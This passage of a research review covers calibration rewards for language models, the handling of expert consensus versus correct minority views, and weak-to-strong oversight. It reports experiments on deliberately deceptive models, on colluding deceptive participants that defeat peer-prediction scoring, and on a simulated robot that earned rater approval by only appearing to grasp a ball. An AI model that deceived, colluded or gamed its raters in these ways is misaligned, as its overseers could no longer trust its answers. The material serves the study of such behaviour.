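The adjustment changes linearly with confidence, so the model does best by reporting 100% when it can expect an above-average reward and 0% otherwise, never a value in between, such as 30%. In experiments, this method and a related one that retrains the reward model still reduced calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. The related method cut it by 6.4 percentage points on school mathematics problems for one model and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. Neither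 method needs known correct answers, which makes them inexpensive, but they therefore match confidence to what the raters like. A correct answer that most raters reject would earn more if the model stated it with low confidence.

### Training on correctness and confidence together

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the combined reward in the table. For each question, the model reasoned, gave an answer, analysed its uncertainty and stated its confidence. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions to be answered from supplied paragraphs.

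For many of these questions, the researchers removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, so some uncertainty was unavoidable. In a separate run, they trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table compares the results with those from training on correctness alone.

| Training and test questions | Accuracy, correctness alone | Accuracy, with Brier | Calibration error, correctness alone | Calibration error, with Brier |
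|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Trained on HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Trained and tested on mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Calibration improved greatly, with almost no loss of accuracy. The reward mattered much more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. Adding that instruction to the model trained on correctness alone reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the Brier-trained model had an error of 0.09 even without the instruction. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) similarly reports that supervised training on labels produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse.

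On unfamiliar questions, the model still had a calibration error of 0.21, which means that its stated confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average. On some unfamiliar datasets, the probabilities it gave to competing answers also added up to more than 100%. That is a problem for anyone who wants a model to divide its confidence between a consensus and a minority view. The model was not trained to do this, since it stated only one answer and one confidence per response. A model that reports 70% confidence in the consensus leaves 30% for all other answers without naming any of them.

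The weight on the Brier penalty also matters. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared many reward formulas on small models. Models trained on the Brier score without a reward for correctness fell to almost zero accuracy, because a model can get a perfect Brier score by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

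Doubling the Brier penalty in the combined reward creates a milder version of this problem. If the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, giving that answer and honestly reporting 30% confidence earns an expected 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12, while "Unknown" with 0% confidence earns zero. "Unknown" earns more whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. With the ordinary penalty, the honest attempt earns an expected 0.09, which is better than answering "Unknown".

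The experiments mostly matched this calculation. On modified HotpotQA questions, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on correctness alone correctly answered 62.7% of the easy questions and 21.0% of the hard ones. With the doubled penalty, it scored 53.0% and 9.6%, a proportionally larger drop on the hard questions. With the ordinary penalty, it scored 63.2% and 20.3%. On one set of difficult mathematics problems, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero, while the ordinary one lowered it by about 1 to 2 points.

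However, a reward can be sound in theory and still train a model poorly. Tan and colleagues proved that another reward gives no incentive to answer wrongly, but training with it cut accuracy on the easier problems in that mathematics set from 53.1% to 33.1%.

The logarithmic score could give models a stronger incentive to report small doubts. It penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome, so the penalty for ruling out a true answer is unlimited. Damani and colleagues warn that this can make a wrong answer score better than an honest attempt. But Tan and colleagues found that a scaled-down version kept accuracy close to that of training on correctness alone. Suppose the consensus has a 95% chance of being right and the model reports about 99.5%. This overconfidence lowers its average reward by 0.014 under the scaled logarithmic score, compared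 with 0.002 under the Brier score. The incentive is still small, but it is more than six times as strong.

Researchers continue to build on the combined reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses it along with confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning.

### When the label is the consensus

Damani and colleagues prove that, under their reward, the best confidence to state is the probability that the answer matches the reference answer. This is the probability of being right if the reference answer is true, but the probability of agreeing with the experts if the reference answer records their consensus.

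Suppose the answer key records the expert consensus, and the model that gives a dissenting view a 30% chance of being true can predict what the experts will say. It receives a reward of 1.0 for stating the consensus with 100% confidence and 0.91 for stating it with 70%. Stating the dissenting view receives −0.09 at 30% confidence and −1 at 100%. The model therefore gets the highest reward by reporting full confidence in the consensus, even if the experts are wrong, so the Brier penalty helps train it to stop reporting its honest doubt.

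A calibration test based on the same answer key would not reveal the problem. Suppose experts answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, and two models always predict the experts' answers. The first model reports 100% confidence, so its calibration error is zero against the key but 10 points against the truth. The second reports 90%, which is perfectly calibrated to the truth but appears underconfident by 10 points against the key. A developer who trusted the test would choose the first model.

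Such training could still help on average. An error of 0.10 against the truth is much smaller than the 0.37 that Damani and colleagues measured after training on correctness alone. But the remaining errors would fall on the questions where a minority is right, and the model would give its wrong answers to those questions with complete confidence.

Random errors in the answer key do less harm than consensus errors. Tan and colleagues note that errors in marking answers can affect a model's confidence. If 5% of labels are flipped at random, the stated confidence that earns the highest expected reward for a view with a 30% chance of being true rises only to 32%. A consensus error moves it to zero, because the model can learn to predict which way the label will be wrong.

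If the model were scored against one randomly chosen expert's answer, which keeps some of the spread of expert votes, it would score best by setting its confidence in each view to the share of experts who hold it. This avoids presenting experts as unanimous when they disagree, but a view held by 30% of doctors does not necessarily have a 30% chance of being true.

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested a related kind of wrong label by training an 8-billion-parameter model to agree with planted wrong answers. The model earned 1 for agreeing, 0.2 for hedging and −1 for contradicting, plus up to 0.5 for confident language. On 1,000 other multiple-choice questions, calibration error rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, which could easily be chance. Wrong labels may therefore do little damage to calibration on other topics, at least in a short training run. Sahoo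 did not measure confidence on the planted questions, where the theory predicts the greatest harm.

This limit doesn't apply when something other than expert opinion determines the label, such as a proof or a test run. In medicine, the label could be a later outcome, such as whether a patient's ulcer returned within a year or whether a trial found a benefit. Suppose three models in 2010 had estimated the chance that a trial would find that eating peanut early prevents allergy, and gave 0%, 30% and 90%. After the 2015 trial found that it does, their Brier penalties would have been 1.0, 0.49 and 0.01, respectively.

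Outcomes can take years to arrive. A model trained only on trials like those in the reviews of medical reversals might also learn to doubt established treatments in general too much, because researchers tend to test the ones already in doubt. Forecasting questions scored by outcomes cover a wider range of events and are discussed in a later section.

Developers could also train a model's calibration on questions with checkable answers and hope that it carries over to medicine. The training labels would then not depend on expert consensus, but the error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets suggests that the model's probabilities would be rough. Its beliefs would also still come from text in which the consensus view is usually more common.

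### What the companies' written rules ask for

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the company asks Claude to base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It also asks Claude to convey no more or less confidence than it has, and to "disagree with experts when it has good reason to". Anthropic treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. Under these rules, a model that gives a dissenting view a 30% chance should neither hide the doubt nor present the dissent as established.

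In the same document, Anthropic says that because Claude talks with so many people, it should be wary of promoting its own views and should help users reason for themselves. Explaining the evidence on both sides and giving a probability would serve both aims better than just announcing that the experts are wrong.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's summary of an earlier version includes a principle called "Seek the truth together". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists that version's rules, which include assuming an objective point of view, avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty. These headings favour accuracy and admitting uncertainty, but unlike Anthropic's text, they do not address a conflict between the evidence and an official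 position. The rule on uncertainty is only a guideline, and according to OpenAI's summary, users and developers can override most guidelines.

A written rule does not establish which answers the reward favours. Anthropic says on the constitution's web page that the document plays a crucial role in training, but that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect it. If raters or a reward model still give higher scores to flat statements of the official position, training can push a model away from the rule. The direct test described earlier could reveal this if one of the two answers gave the minority view the probability the evidence supports.

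## Trials of methods that keep or recover dissent

Researchers have tried to improve on majority labels in two ways. Some methods keep the disagreement on record, which is inexpensive and fairly easy. Others try to identify when the minority is right without already knowing the correct answer, which is much harder and depends on conditions that a group of experts may not meet.

### Keeping disagreement on record

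A soft label records how people's judgements were divided, such as 70–30. In *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected about 50 human judgements of each of 10,000 small photographs and trained image classifiers on the resulting shares. These classifiers did better on unfamiliar sets of images than classifiers trained on single labels. The researchers still counted the standard label as correct, so the experiment shows that recording disagreement can improve training but doesn't show that the dissenters were right.

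Soft labels reduce a reward model's penalty on a correct minority but do not remove it, as the earlier calculation showed. They also record how large the minority is, but not who belongs to it.

Predicting each rater's label separately preserves more information about dissent than a soft label does. It can show, for example, that the same few doctors dissent on every question about antibiotics. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) trained a language model with shared inner layers and one output per rater, to learn how each person tends to label. Across seven tasks on hate speech and emotion, it predicted the majority label as well as or better than a model trained on majority labels alone. The spread between its outputs also tracked disagreement among the raters better than standard measures of uncertainty did. But the study mainly tested agreement with the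 majority, and its tasks had no independent answers that could show whether a minority was right.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) lets developers choose whose views count. A model predicts how each rater in a dataset would judge a new comment. The developer specifies the make-up of a jury, the system repeatedly draws raters who match it, and their predicted verdicts decide the result. In a field test, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of decisions about whether online comments were toxic. For a factual question, a developer could use the same tool to put bacteriologists on a jury about ulcers. That would have helped in 1985, but only a developer who already suspected that the gastroenterologists were missing something would have thought to do it.

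Reward models that output a range of scores preserve less information about dissent than a model of each rater does, because a wide range can reflect disagreement about an answer's length as easily as disagreement about its facts. In the *Diverging Preferences* tests described earlier, models that output a range were only somewhat better than ordinary reward models at identifying answers that divide people.

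Unlike a written minority opinion, none of these methods records why anyone disagreed. In 1997 an NIH panel declined to recommend mammograms for all women in their forties, and two of its members attached a minority report arguing that the panel had understated the benefits and overstated the risks. US advice has since moved towards their view. A rubric writer who had read both documents at the time could have given credit for explaining the dispute, whereas one who had seen only the vote count would have known just that two members disagreed. The reasons alone would not have settled who was right, since a mistaken minority can also write a persuasive report.

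Summaries written by language models may leave out dissenting opinions. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes a model that drafts statements a divided group can accept. Its developers warn that someone could misrepresent the minority by presenting such a statement as unanimous. They also did not train the model specifically for factual accuracy.

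Simulating experts with language models is not a reliable substitute for asking them. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), groups of models started from the beliefs of human participants and re-enacted their discussions of a logic puzzle. The models ended up agreeing more than the people had. On a reworded puzzle with the same logic, models that reasoned before answering agreed almost completely, and mostly on wrong answers. A developer who used such a simulation to look for dissent on a panel might wrongly conclude that there was none.

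Votes alone cannot identify the correct side, so the methods in the rest of this section also use either patterns across many questions or people's predictions of one another's votes.

### Weighting raters by estimated accuracy

If some raters are more accurate than others, their votes should count for more. Ai, Pan and colleagues give the best weights in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026). For a question with two options and raters whose errors are independent, a rater who is right with probability x should have a weight of

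ln(x/(1 − x))

A rater who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. With these weights, a single correct rater of the first kind can outvote up to seven raters of the second kind who are wrong.

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate how accurate each rater is without an answer key, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. The method usually starts with the majority answers as a rough guess at the truth. It calculates how often each rater makes each type of error compared with that guess, then revises the guess by giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

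Weighting raters by their agreement with the majority works well when they make different mistakes. But suppose ten doctors answer 100 yes-or-no questions. All ten are right on 80 of them, and on each of the other 20, nine give the same wrong answer and the tenth is right. Compared with the majority answers, the nine seem to be right every time and the tenth only 80% of the time. The next round gives the nine more weight, so the estimated answers stay the same and the calculation stops. The method ranks the doctors backwards, since the tenth is actually right every time and the other nine are right 80% of the time.

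The assumption of independent errors causes this result. Under that assumption, nine people are far less likely to all make the same 20 mistakes than one person is to make 20 mistakes. The method therefore assigns a higher probability to the one person being wrong, and more questions of the same kind raise that probability further.

A developer can avoid this problem by measuring accuracy on questions with known answers, ideally including some on which the consensus was once wrong. The tenth doctor would then receive the highest weight. Past accuracy is still an imperfect guide to a new question. Linus Pauling would have received a very high weight on quasicrystals because of his record in chemistry, but he was wrong about them.

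### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Prelec, Seung and McCoy developed a rule that works on a single question, with no record of past accuracy. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The rule then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

The paper's main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is a large, famous city. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they can guess that most others don't. A second question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. The table uses the paper's idealized model, in which respondents reason perfectly from limited evidence.

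| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical, so no method that uses only those could answer both questions correctly. The predictions differ because respondents consider how people would vote if the answer were yes and if it were no. If Philadelphia were the capital, about 95% of people would say so in this model. Respondents don't know which case they are in, so they predict a figure between 95% and the actual 67%. The correct answer, no, therefore gets more votes than they predict. For Columbia the two figures are 67% and 17%, so respondents predict fewer yes votes than there actually are.

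Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote overall, 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. It also matched biopsy results better than a majority vote did when 25 dermatologists judged from photographs whether skin lesions were malignant.

The clearest case of a correct minority being outvoted involved art professionals estimating the prices of modern artworks. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Every member knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once per person. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

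These results probably overstate the benefit for ordinary questions. Every item about state capitals named the state's most populous city, which invites mistakes such as thinking Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The researchers also chose general knowledge questions so that the majority had been wrong on about half of them in a pilot. When a panel's majority is usually right, the rule has fewer errors to fix and more chances to overturn a right answer.

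The rule also depends on the minority knowing that it is a minority. Suppose 30% of doctors hold the correct view and the other 70% predict, on average, that 20% of doctors hold it. If the correct doctors predict 35%, the average prediction is 24.5%. The actual share is higher, so their view is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it. But if they work at hospitals where most colleagues agree with them, they may predict 70%. The average prediction then rises to 35%, above the actual 30%, and the rule rejects the correct view.

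Rare views create the opposite risk, that a wrong minority wins. If 3% of virologists in 1995 had agreed with Peter Duesberg that HIV was harmless, and their colleagues had predicted 2% on average, his view would have won because it had more support than predicted. The idealized model assumes that people do not make such prediction errors, but real experts have little reason to know whether a fringe view has 2% or 3% support. A developer could require a larger gap between actual and predicted support before overturning a big majority, but this would miss some correct minorities.

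Finally, Prelec and colleagues guarantee only that the rule selects the best answer given what the respondents know, and they note that this answer can still be wrong if the evidence is incomplete or misleading. If every doctor gives the same wrong answer, the correct answer gets no votes, so it cannot be more popular than predicted.

### Groups of language models

Language models can easily provide votes and predictions, but the surprisingly popular rule has worked less well with them than with people. Ai and colleagues formed 16 groups of four models, one from each of four families, and tested the groups on three datasets. The table shows the number of groups in which each method beat a majority vote and the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

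| Task | Surprisingly popular rule | Dawid-Skene weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the preferred of two answers (UltraFeedback) | 15 of 16 groups, +1.5 | 15 of 16 groups, +1.6 |
| Four-option exam questions (MMLU) | 0 of 16 groups, −2.3 | 16 of 16 groups, +1.0 |
| Predicting who will listen to a health message (ARMMAN) | 4 of 16 groups, −2.7 | 15 of 16 groups, +2.1 |

The rule did worse than majority voting in every group on MMLU, the only one of the three datasets that tests factual knowledge. On UltraFeedback, where the labels record preferences, it nearly always did better. These results count against the rule on factual questions, but they don't show that majority voting is better for language models in general.

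A small example from the paper shows one reason the rule can pick a wrong answer. Two models are always right, and two others guess at random between two options. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied 2–2. The accurate models always agree, so each one's answer is easy to predict from the other's. The guessers' agreement is less predictable, so the rule picks their wrong answer.

Ai and colleagues estimated the models' predictions of each other's answers from how often each pair agreed across the whole dataset, after shuffling the order of the options, rather than asking the models directly. A model's estimated prediction is therefore the same on a trick question as on an easy one. It can't reflect an expectation that most others will wrongly choose Philadelphia, and the original rule depends on such expectations.

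In *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026), Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues sampled five open models 25 times each per question, asking for an answer, a confidence level and a predicted share of votes. None of their five ways of combining the responses, including the surprisingly popular rule, was consistently more accurate than a single response. On questions about events after the models' training, every method did about as well as guessing. The models were better at predicting what other models would say than at identifying the correct answer.

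On yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. This is partly because the exam excluded questions that leading models could answer, so any signal that follows what models tend to believe should often be wrong on the questions that remain. On the other datasets, the opposite answer was right about half the time, so the signal carried almost no information there.

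Shared errors explain much of the failure. When several models missed the same mathematics problem, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Some of the agreement is unrelated to knowledge. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models random strings of characters and made them choose A, B, C or D, some pairs' choices still had a correlation of up to 0.35. Repeated answers from one model can share errors too. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) drew three more answers to each question. All three repeated the mistake in four of nine audited errors by a DeepSeek model and two of eight by Claude Sonnet.

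Better weights can recover some correct minority answers from such groups. Ai and colleagues estimated each model's accuracy from how often pairs of models agreed, then used those estimates to calculate the best weights. On 13,886 MMLU questions for which at least two of the four strongest models had chosen the same wrong option, this weighting raised accuracy from 17.2% to 24.8%, a useful gain that still left the group wrong on three-quarters of the questions. *A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs* extends Dawid and Skene's model by using the probabilities that models give their answers and allowing for answers that are related in meaning.

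Liu found that, on all seven reasoning benchmarks tested, choosing the answer that several models agreed on was more accurate than asking one model to check the candidate answers. A developer without an answer key may therefore benefit from consulting several models, as long as they don't treat agreement as proof.

### The Bayesian Truth Serum as a reward

The surprisingly popular rule chooses an answer for the group. To train a model, a developer needs a score for each response. Prelec had already proposed one in 2004, the Bayesian Truth Serum, to encourage honest answers to survey questions that nobody can check. A respondent who gives answer a receives

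score = ln(x̄ₐ/ȳₐ) + α Σₖ x̄ₖ ln(yₖ/x̄ₖ)

Here x̄ₖ is the share of respondents who gave answer k, yₖ is the share this respondent predicted, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first part rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second part penalizes inaccurate predictions and is zero only for a perfect one. The weight α is usually 1.

In the Philadelphia example, the no voters earn 0.62 from the first part of the reward and the yes voters earn −0.19. The no voters also predict the vote more accurately. Their total is 0.61, compared with −0.31 for the yes voters, so a correct minority gets the higher reward without anyone checking the correct answer.

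In August 2026, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy reported a trial of this score in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. Each prompt contained a true-or-false question and a user's opinion about it. The model answered and predicted what percentage of people would say "true". The trial treated 64 of the model's responses to the same question as the respondents. Group-relative training used the resulting scores as rewards and did not use the correct answers.

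The researchers then asked 100 new questions with and without the user's opinion. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the share of answers that changed fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy with the opinion rose from 80% to 93%, and accuracy without it fell by 2 points, which could easily be chance. Training on correct answers reduced the share that changed to about 5%, so the score worked about as well as an answer key for this model.

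Other models benefited less. With the ordinary prompt, the share of changed answers rose by 1 to 3 points for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and fell by 9 points for Phi-3. The researchers had to choose the Phi-3 version by hand, using correct answers, because later in training the model gave the same answer to everything. All five models improved in a separate test of whether they hold their position through several rounds of pressure, and three of the improvements were statistically significant.

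The theory also explains only part of the result. Training on the second part of the score alone reduced the share of changed answers by 14 percentage points, although that part does not depend on which answer the model gives. Training on the first part alone made the model collapse onto a single answer. The method also used about 80 times as much computing as ordinary training on examples with known answers, which reduced the share of changed answers to 1%.

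For correct minority positions, the main limit is that all 64 respondents are the same model. The reward encourages the model to say what it would have said without the user's opinion, which could protect a correct dissenting answer from a user who insists on the consensus. But Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that the reward will also preserve the model's mistaken beliefs. Their proofs also allow a group in which every respondent states the opposite of its belief to earn as much as an honest group. They expect training to avoid this because models start out mostly honest.

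### Peer prediction between models

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), Qiu, Carroll and Allen score full written answers, including the reasoning, with a form of peer prediction. This method scores an answer by how well it helps predict other participants' answers. Several participants, usually language models, answer the same question. Another model only predicts answers and can be much weaker than the participants. The researchers call this model the expert, but it is called the predictor here to avoid confusion with human experts.

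The predictor first estimates how likely one participant's answer is with no help. It then reads a second participant's answer and estimates again. The second participant, called the source, earns the improvement:

score = ln P(other's answer, after reading the source) − ln P(other's answer, before)

If reading the source raises the probability from 20% to 40%, the source earns ln 2, or 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the source loses 0.69. The participants take turns as the source, and each one's scores are added up.

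Qiu and colleagues argue that a correct answer could help to predict wrong ones, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who falls for the trick cannot foresee the right answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. An answer that explains why 10 cents is tempting helps a reader anticipate both replies.

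A made-up example shows how much the correct participant's score depends on that explanation. Suppose one participant says 5 cents and three say 10, and the predictor starts by giving each reply a 50% chance. Reading a "10 cents" answer raises its estimate for another "10 cents" to 80%. Each mistaken participant then gains 0.47 from each of the other two mistaken ones and loses 0.92 on the correct one, for a total of about 0.02. If the correct participant explains the common mistake well enough to raise the estimate for "10 cents" to 70%, they score 1.01 and win. If they say only "5 cents" and the predictor assumes that others will agree, the estimate for "10 cents" drops to 20% and they score −2.75. To win, a lone correct answer therefore needs to help the predictor foresee the others' mistake.

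To test the score in training, the researchers first made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model deceptive by training it on 50,000 misleading answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, using a predictor with 0.135 billion parameters, about one-sixtieth the size of the model. This second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of an AI judge with 7 billion parameters. The same training made little difference to an ordinary Llama model. The method could restore accuracy that deceptive training had suppressed, but the experiment gives no evidence that it corrects mistakes that don't come from deceptive training.

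Peer prediction was also better than AI judges at detecting deception by much stronger models. Judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the predictor's size. The researchers suggest that a weak predictor relies more on what it reads, so a misleading answer makes its predictions less accurate and gets a lower score.

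However, detecting lies is different from detecting errors. Qiu and colleagues also measured the correlation between each score and whether the answer was right.

| Parameters of predictor or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

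With a predictor of 3 or 7 billion parameters, correct answers tended to get lower scores than wrong ones. The researchers note that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome are usually small, which explains why these figures are small but not why some are negative. Results also varied by subject area: the correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A developer would need to check the method on questions with known answers before using it in a new field.

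Collusion is another weakness, because the theory considers one participant lying while the others stay honest. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two participants were deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter predictor, honest answers kept their advantage when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. Even without colluding, experts who share a mistake can give answers that are just as useful for predicting one another.

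The proof that participants do best by answering honestly also assumes shared priors, meaning that everyone starts with the same expectations about how people's answers relate. Two doctors do not share priors if one expects colleagues to answer as textbooks do and the other expects them to follow recent trials. Qiu and colleagues prove that a large and diverse pool can make up for limited differences in priors. With moderate differences (the theorem's two measures of variation adding up to 2) and a four-option question, the theorem requires about 1,500 participants and as many predictors to guarantee, with 95% probability, that nobody can gain more than 0.1 by lying. The training experiment used four participants and one predictor. The bound is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller pools may work, though the theorem does not guarantee it.

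Even with enough participants and the right priors, the guarantee covers only sincerity. Doctors who honestly believed that acid caused ulcers would have had no reason to change their answers. It may be safer to use these scores to decide which labels to check, since a wrong signal would then waste a check instead of rewarding a false answer. If a panel has labelled 1,000 questions and the developer can search the trial evidence on only 50, the best ones to check are probably those where the minority was larger than the panel predicted, or where a rater with a good record on questions with known answers disagreed.

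## Experiments with overseers who know less than the system

A weak overseer is a person or model that judges a system more capable than itself at the task. As the system improves, such a judge will reject more of its correct answers, even if the judge's own accuracy stays the same. Suppose the judges are right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A model that is right on 82 must be right on at least 2 questions where the judges are wrong, and a model that is right on 95 must be right on at least 15. If the judges' verdicts determine the reward, training penalizes those correct answers.

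### Does a strong model copy a weak overseer's mistakes?

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by using a small language model in place of the human judge. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. They measured the share of the gap that the student recovered:

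(student − overseer) / (ceiling − overseer)

If the overseer scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the overseer and the ceiling. A student that copied its overseer perfectly would recover none of it.

On 22 language datasets, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level overseer typically recovered about half the gap. On the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Of the three kinds of task in the experiments (the third was chess puzzles), this one is the closest to a reward built from expert judgement, and students did poorly on it at every size.

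The students did copy some mistakes. If an overseer is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must repeat the overseer's mistakes on at least 10% of the questions. Burns and colleagues found this pattern on all their tasks, although larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. Longer training made the problem worse. When the student was much stronger than the overseer, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell during the first pass through the training data.

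The copying fell when the training objective included a term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. For the smallest overseer and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term would also protect a correct minority answer that the student already favours, but it would strengthen the mistaken consensus if the student had learned that from its training text.

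Burns and colleagues warn that copying may be harder to avoid with human overseers than it was in their experiment. A large model has little reason to have learned a small model's errors, but it has read a great deal about what people believe. Medical consensus is especially easy to learn because guidelines and textbooks state it. A student could therefore easily predict what doctors will say and give that answer even when it is wrong.

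Later theory supports the concern. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reviews an earlier framework in which students surpass their overseers when the students cannot fit the overseers' mistakes.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) similarly concludes that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. So the most accurate overseer is not always the best teacher. An overseer who is right 80% of the time, but whose errors all follow one simple rule, could produce a worse student than one who is right 75% of the time and makes scattered errors.

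*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three common explanations for students that surpass their teachers: greater capacity, stronger regularization (limits on how closely a model fits its data), and training that stops before the student learns the teacher's errors. If either of the last two is right, a developer who trains harder on the same labels will lose the benefit. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) advises against excessive training and concludes that the overseer must be accurate and well calibrated.

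### Random errors and systematic errors

Researchers disagree about how much harm labeling errors do. Optimists point out that neural networks tolerate a surprising number of wrong labels. An image classifier can learn handwritten digits from data with 20 random labels for every correct one. The random labels add about two to each of the ten digits, so the correct digit gets about three labels and every other digit gets two, and the network learns the most common label.

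Pessimists reply that human errors are not random. If all 20 wrong labels named the same digit, the network would learn that digit. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. The hand sometimes earned approval by moving in front of the ball, where it only appeared to grasp the ball. Because the raters' mistakes depended on the hand's position, they formed a pattern that training could reinforce.

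Both sides are right about the errors they describe, and Yue and Vance tested both kinds in experiments with AI judges. To imitate random error, they built a grader that rewarded an arbitrary 35% of possible wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% of its wrong answers to new questions, as chance would produce. The model had memorized particular mistakes without learning a wider pattern.

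Systematic grading errors spread much further. Of the 750 training questions, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered twelve about the capitals of former countries. A strict AI judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, on questions outside the training set, the model said "I don't know" for 98% of the former capitals it had known. To confirm the cause, the researchers changed a more lenient grader's verdicts on only the twelve answers. The model said "I don't know" for 5% of the former capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and for 90% when it rejected them all.

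The model could still name the capitals when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", answering 94% of the refused questions correctly. A developer could easily have missed the change, because overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate were about the same as after training with equally strict random rejections. A majority vote of five strict judges did not help, because the judges were unsure about the same answers.

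In this experiment, the correct answers lost to "I don't know", which earned half a point. When the experts are wrong, a reward signal built from their consensus would give a full point to a specific wrong answer. Yue and Vance did not test that case, but their result suggests that penalizing a few correct dissenting answers could affect the model's answers on a whole topic if it can recognize what those dissenting answers have in common.

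Correct verdicts on single questions generalize far less to other questions. Training with graders that knew the true answers corrected only about one in a hundred answers on new questions. Fixing the answer key for a few reversed medical practices would therefore probably not teach a model which other practices are wrong.

A student may also learn simply to match the consensus, as the reward model in an earlier example did, because the consensus is usually right. Researchers call this kind of misleading pattern a spurious correlation. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses when students fail for this reason and proposes retraining them on the examples where they are most confident. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes learning which of the overseer's labels to trust. Neither approach has an obvious way to find a mistake that the student and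 the overseer both make confidently.

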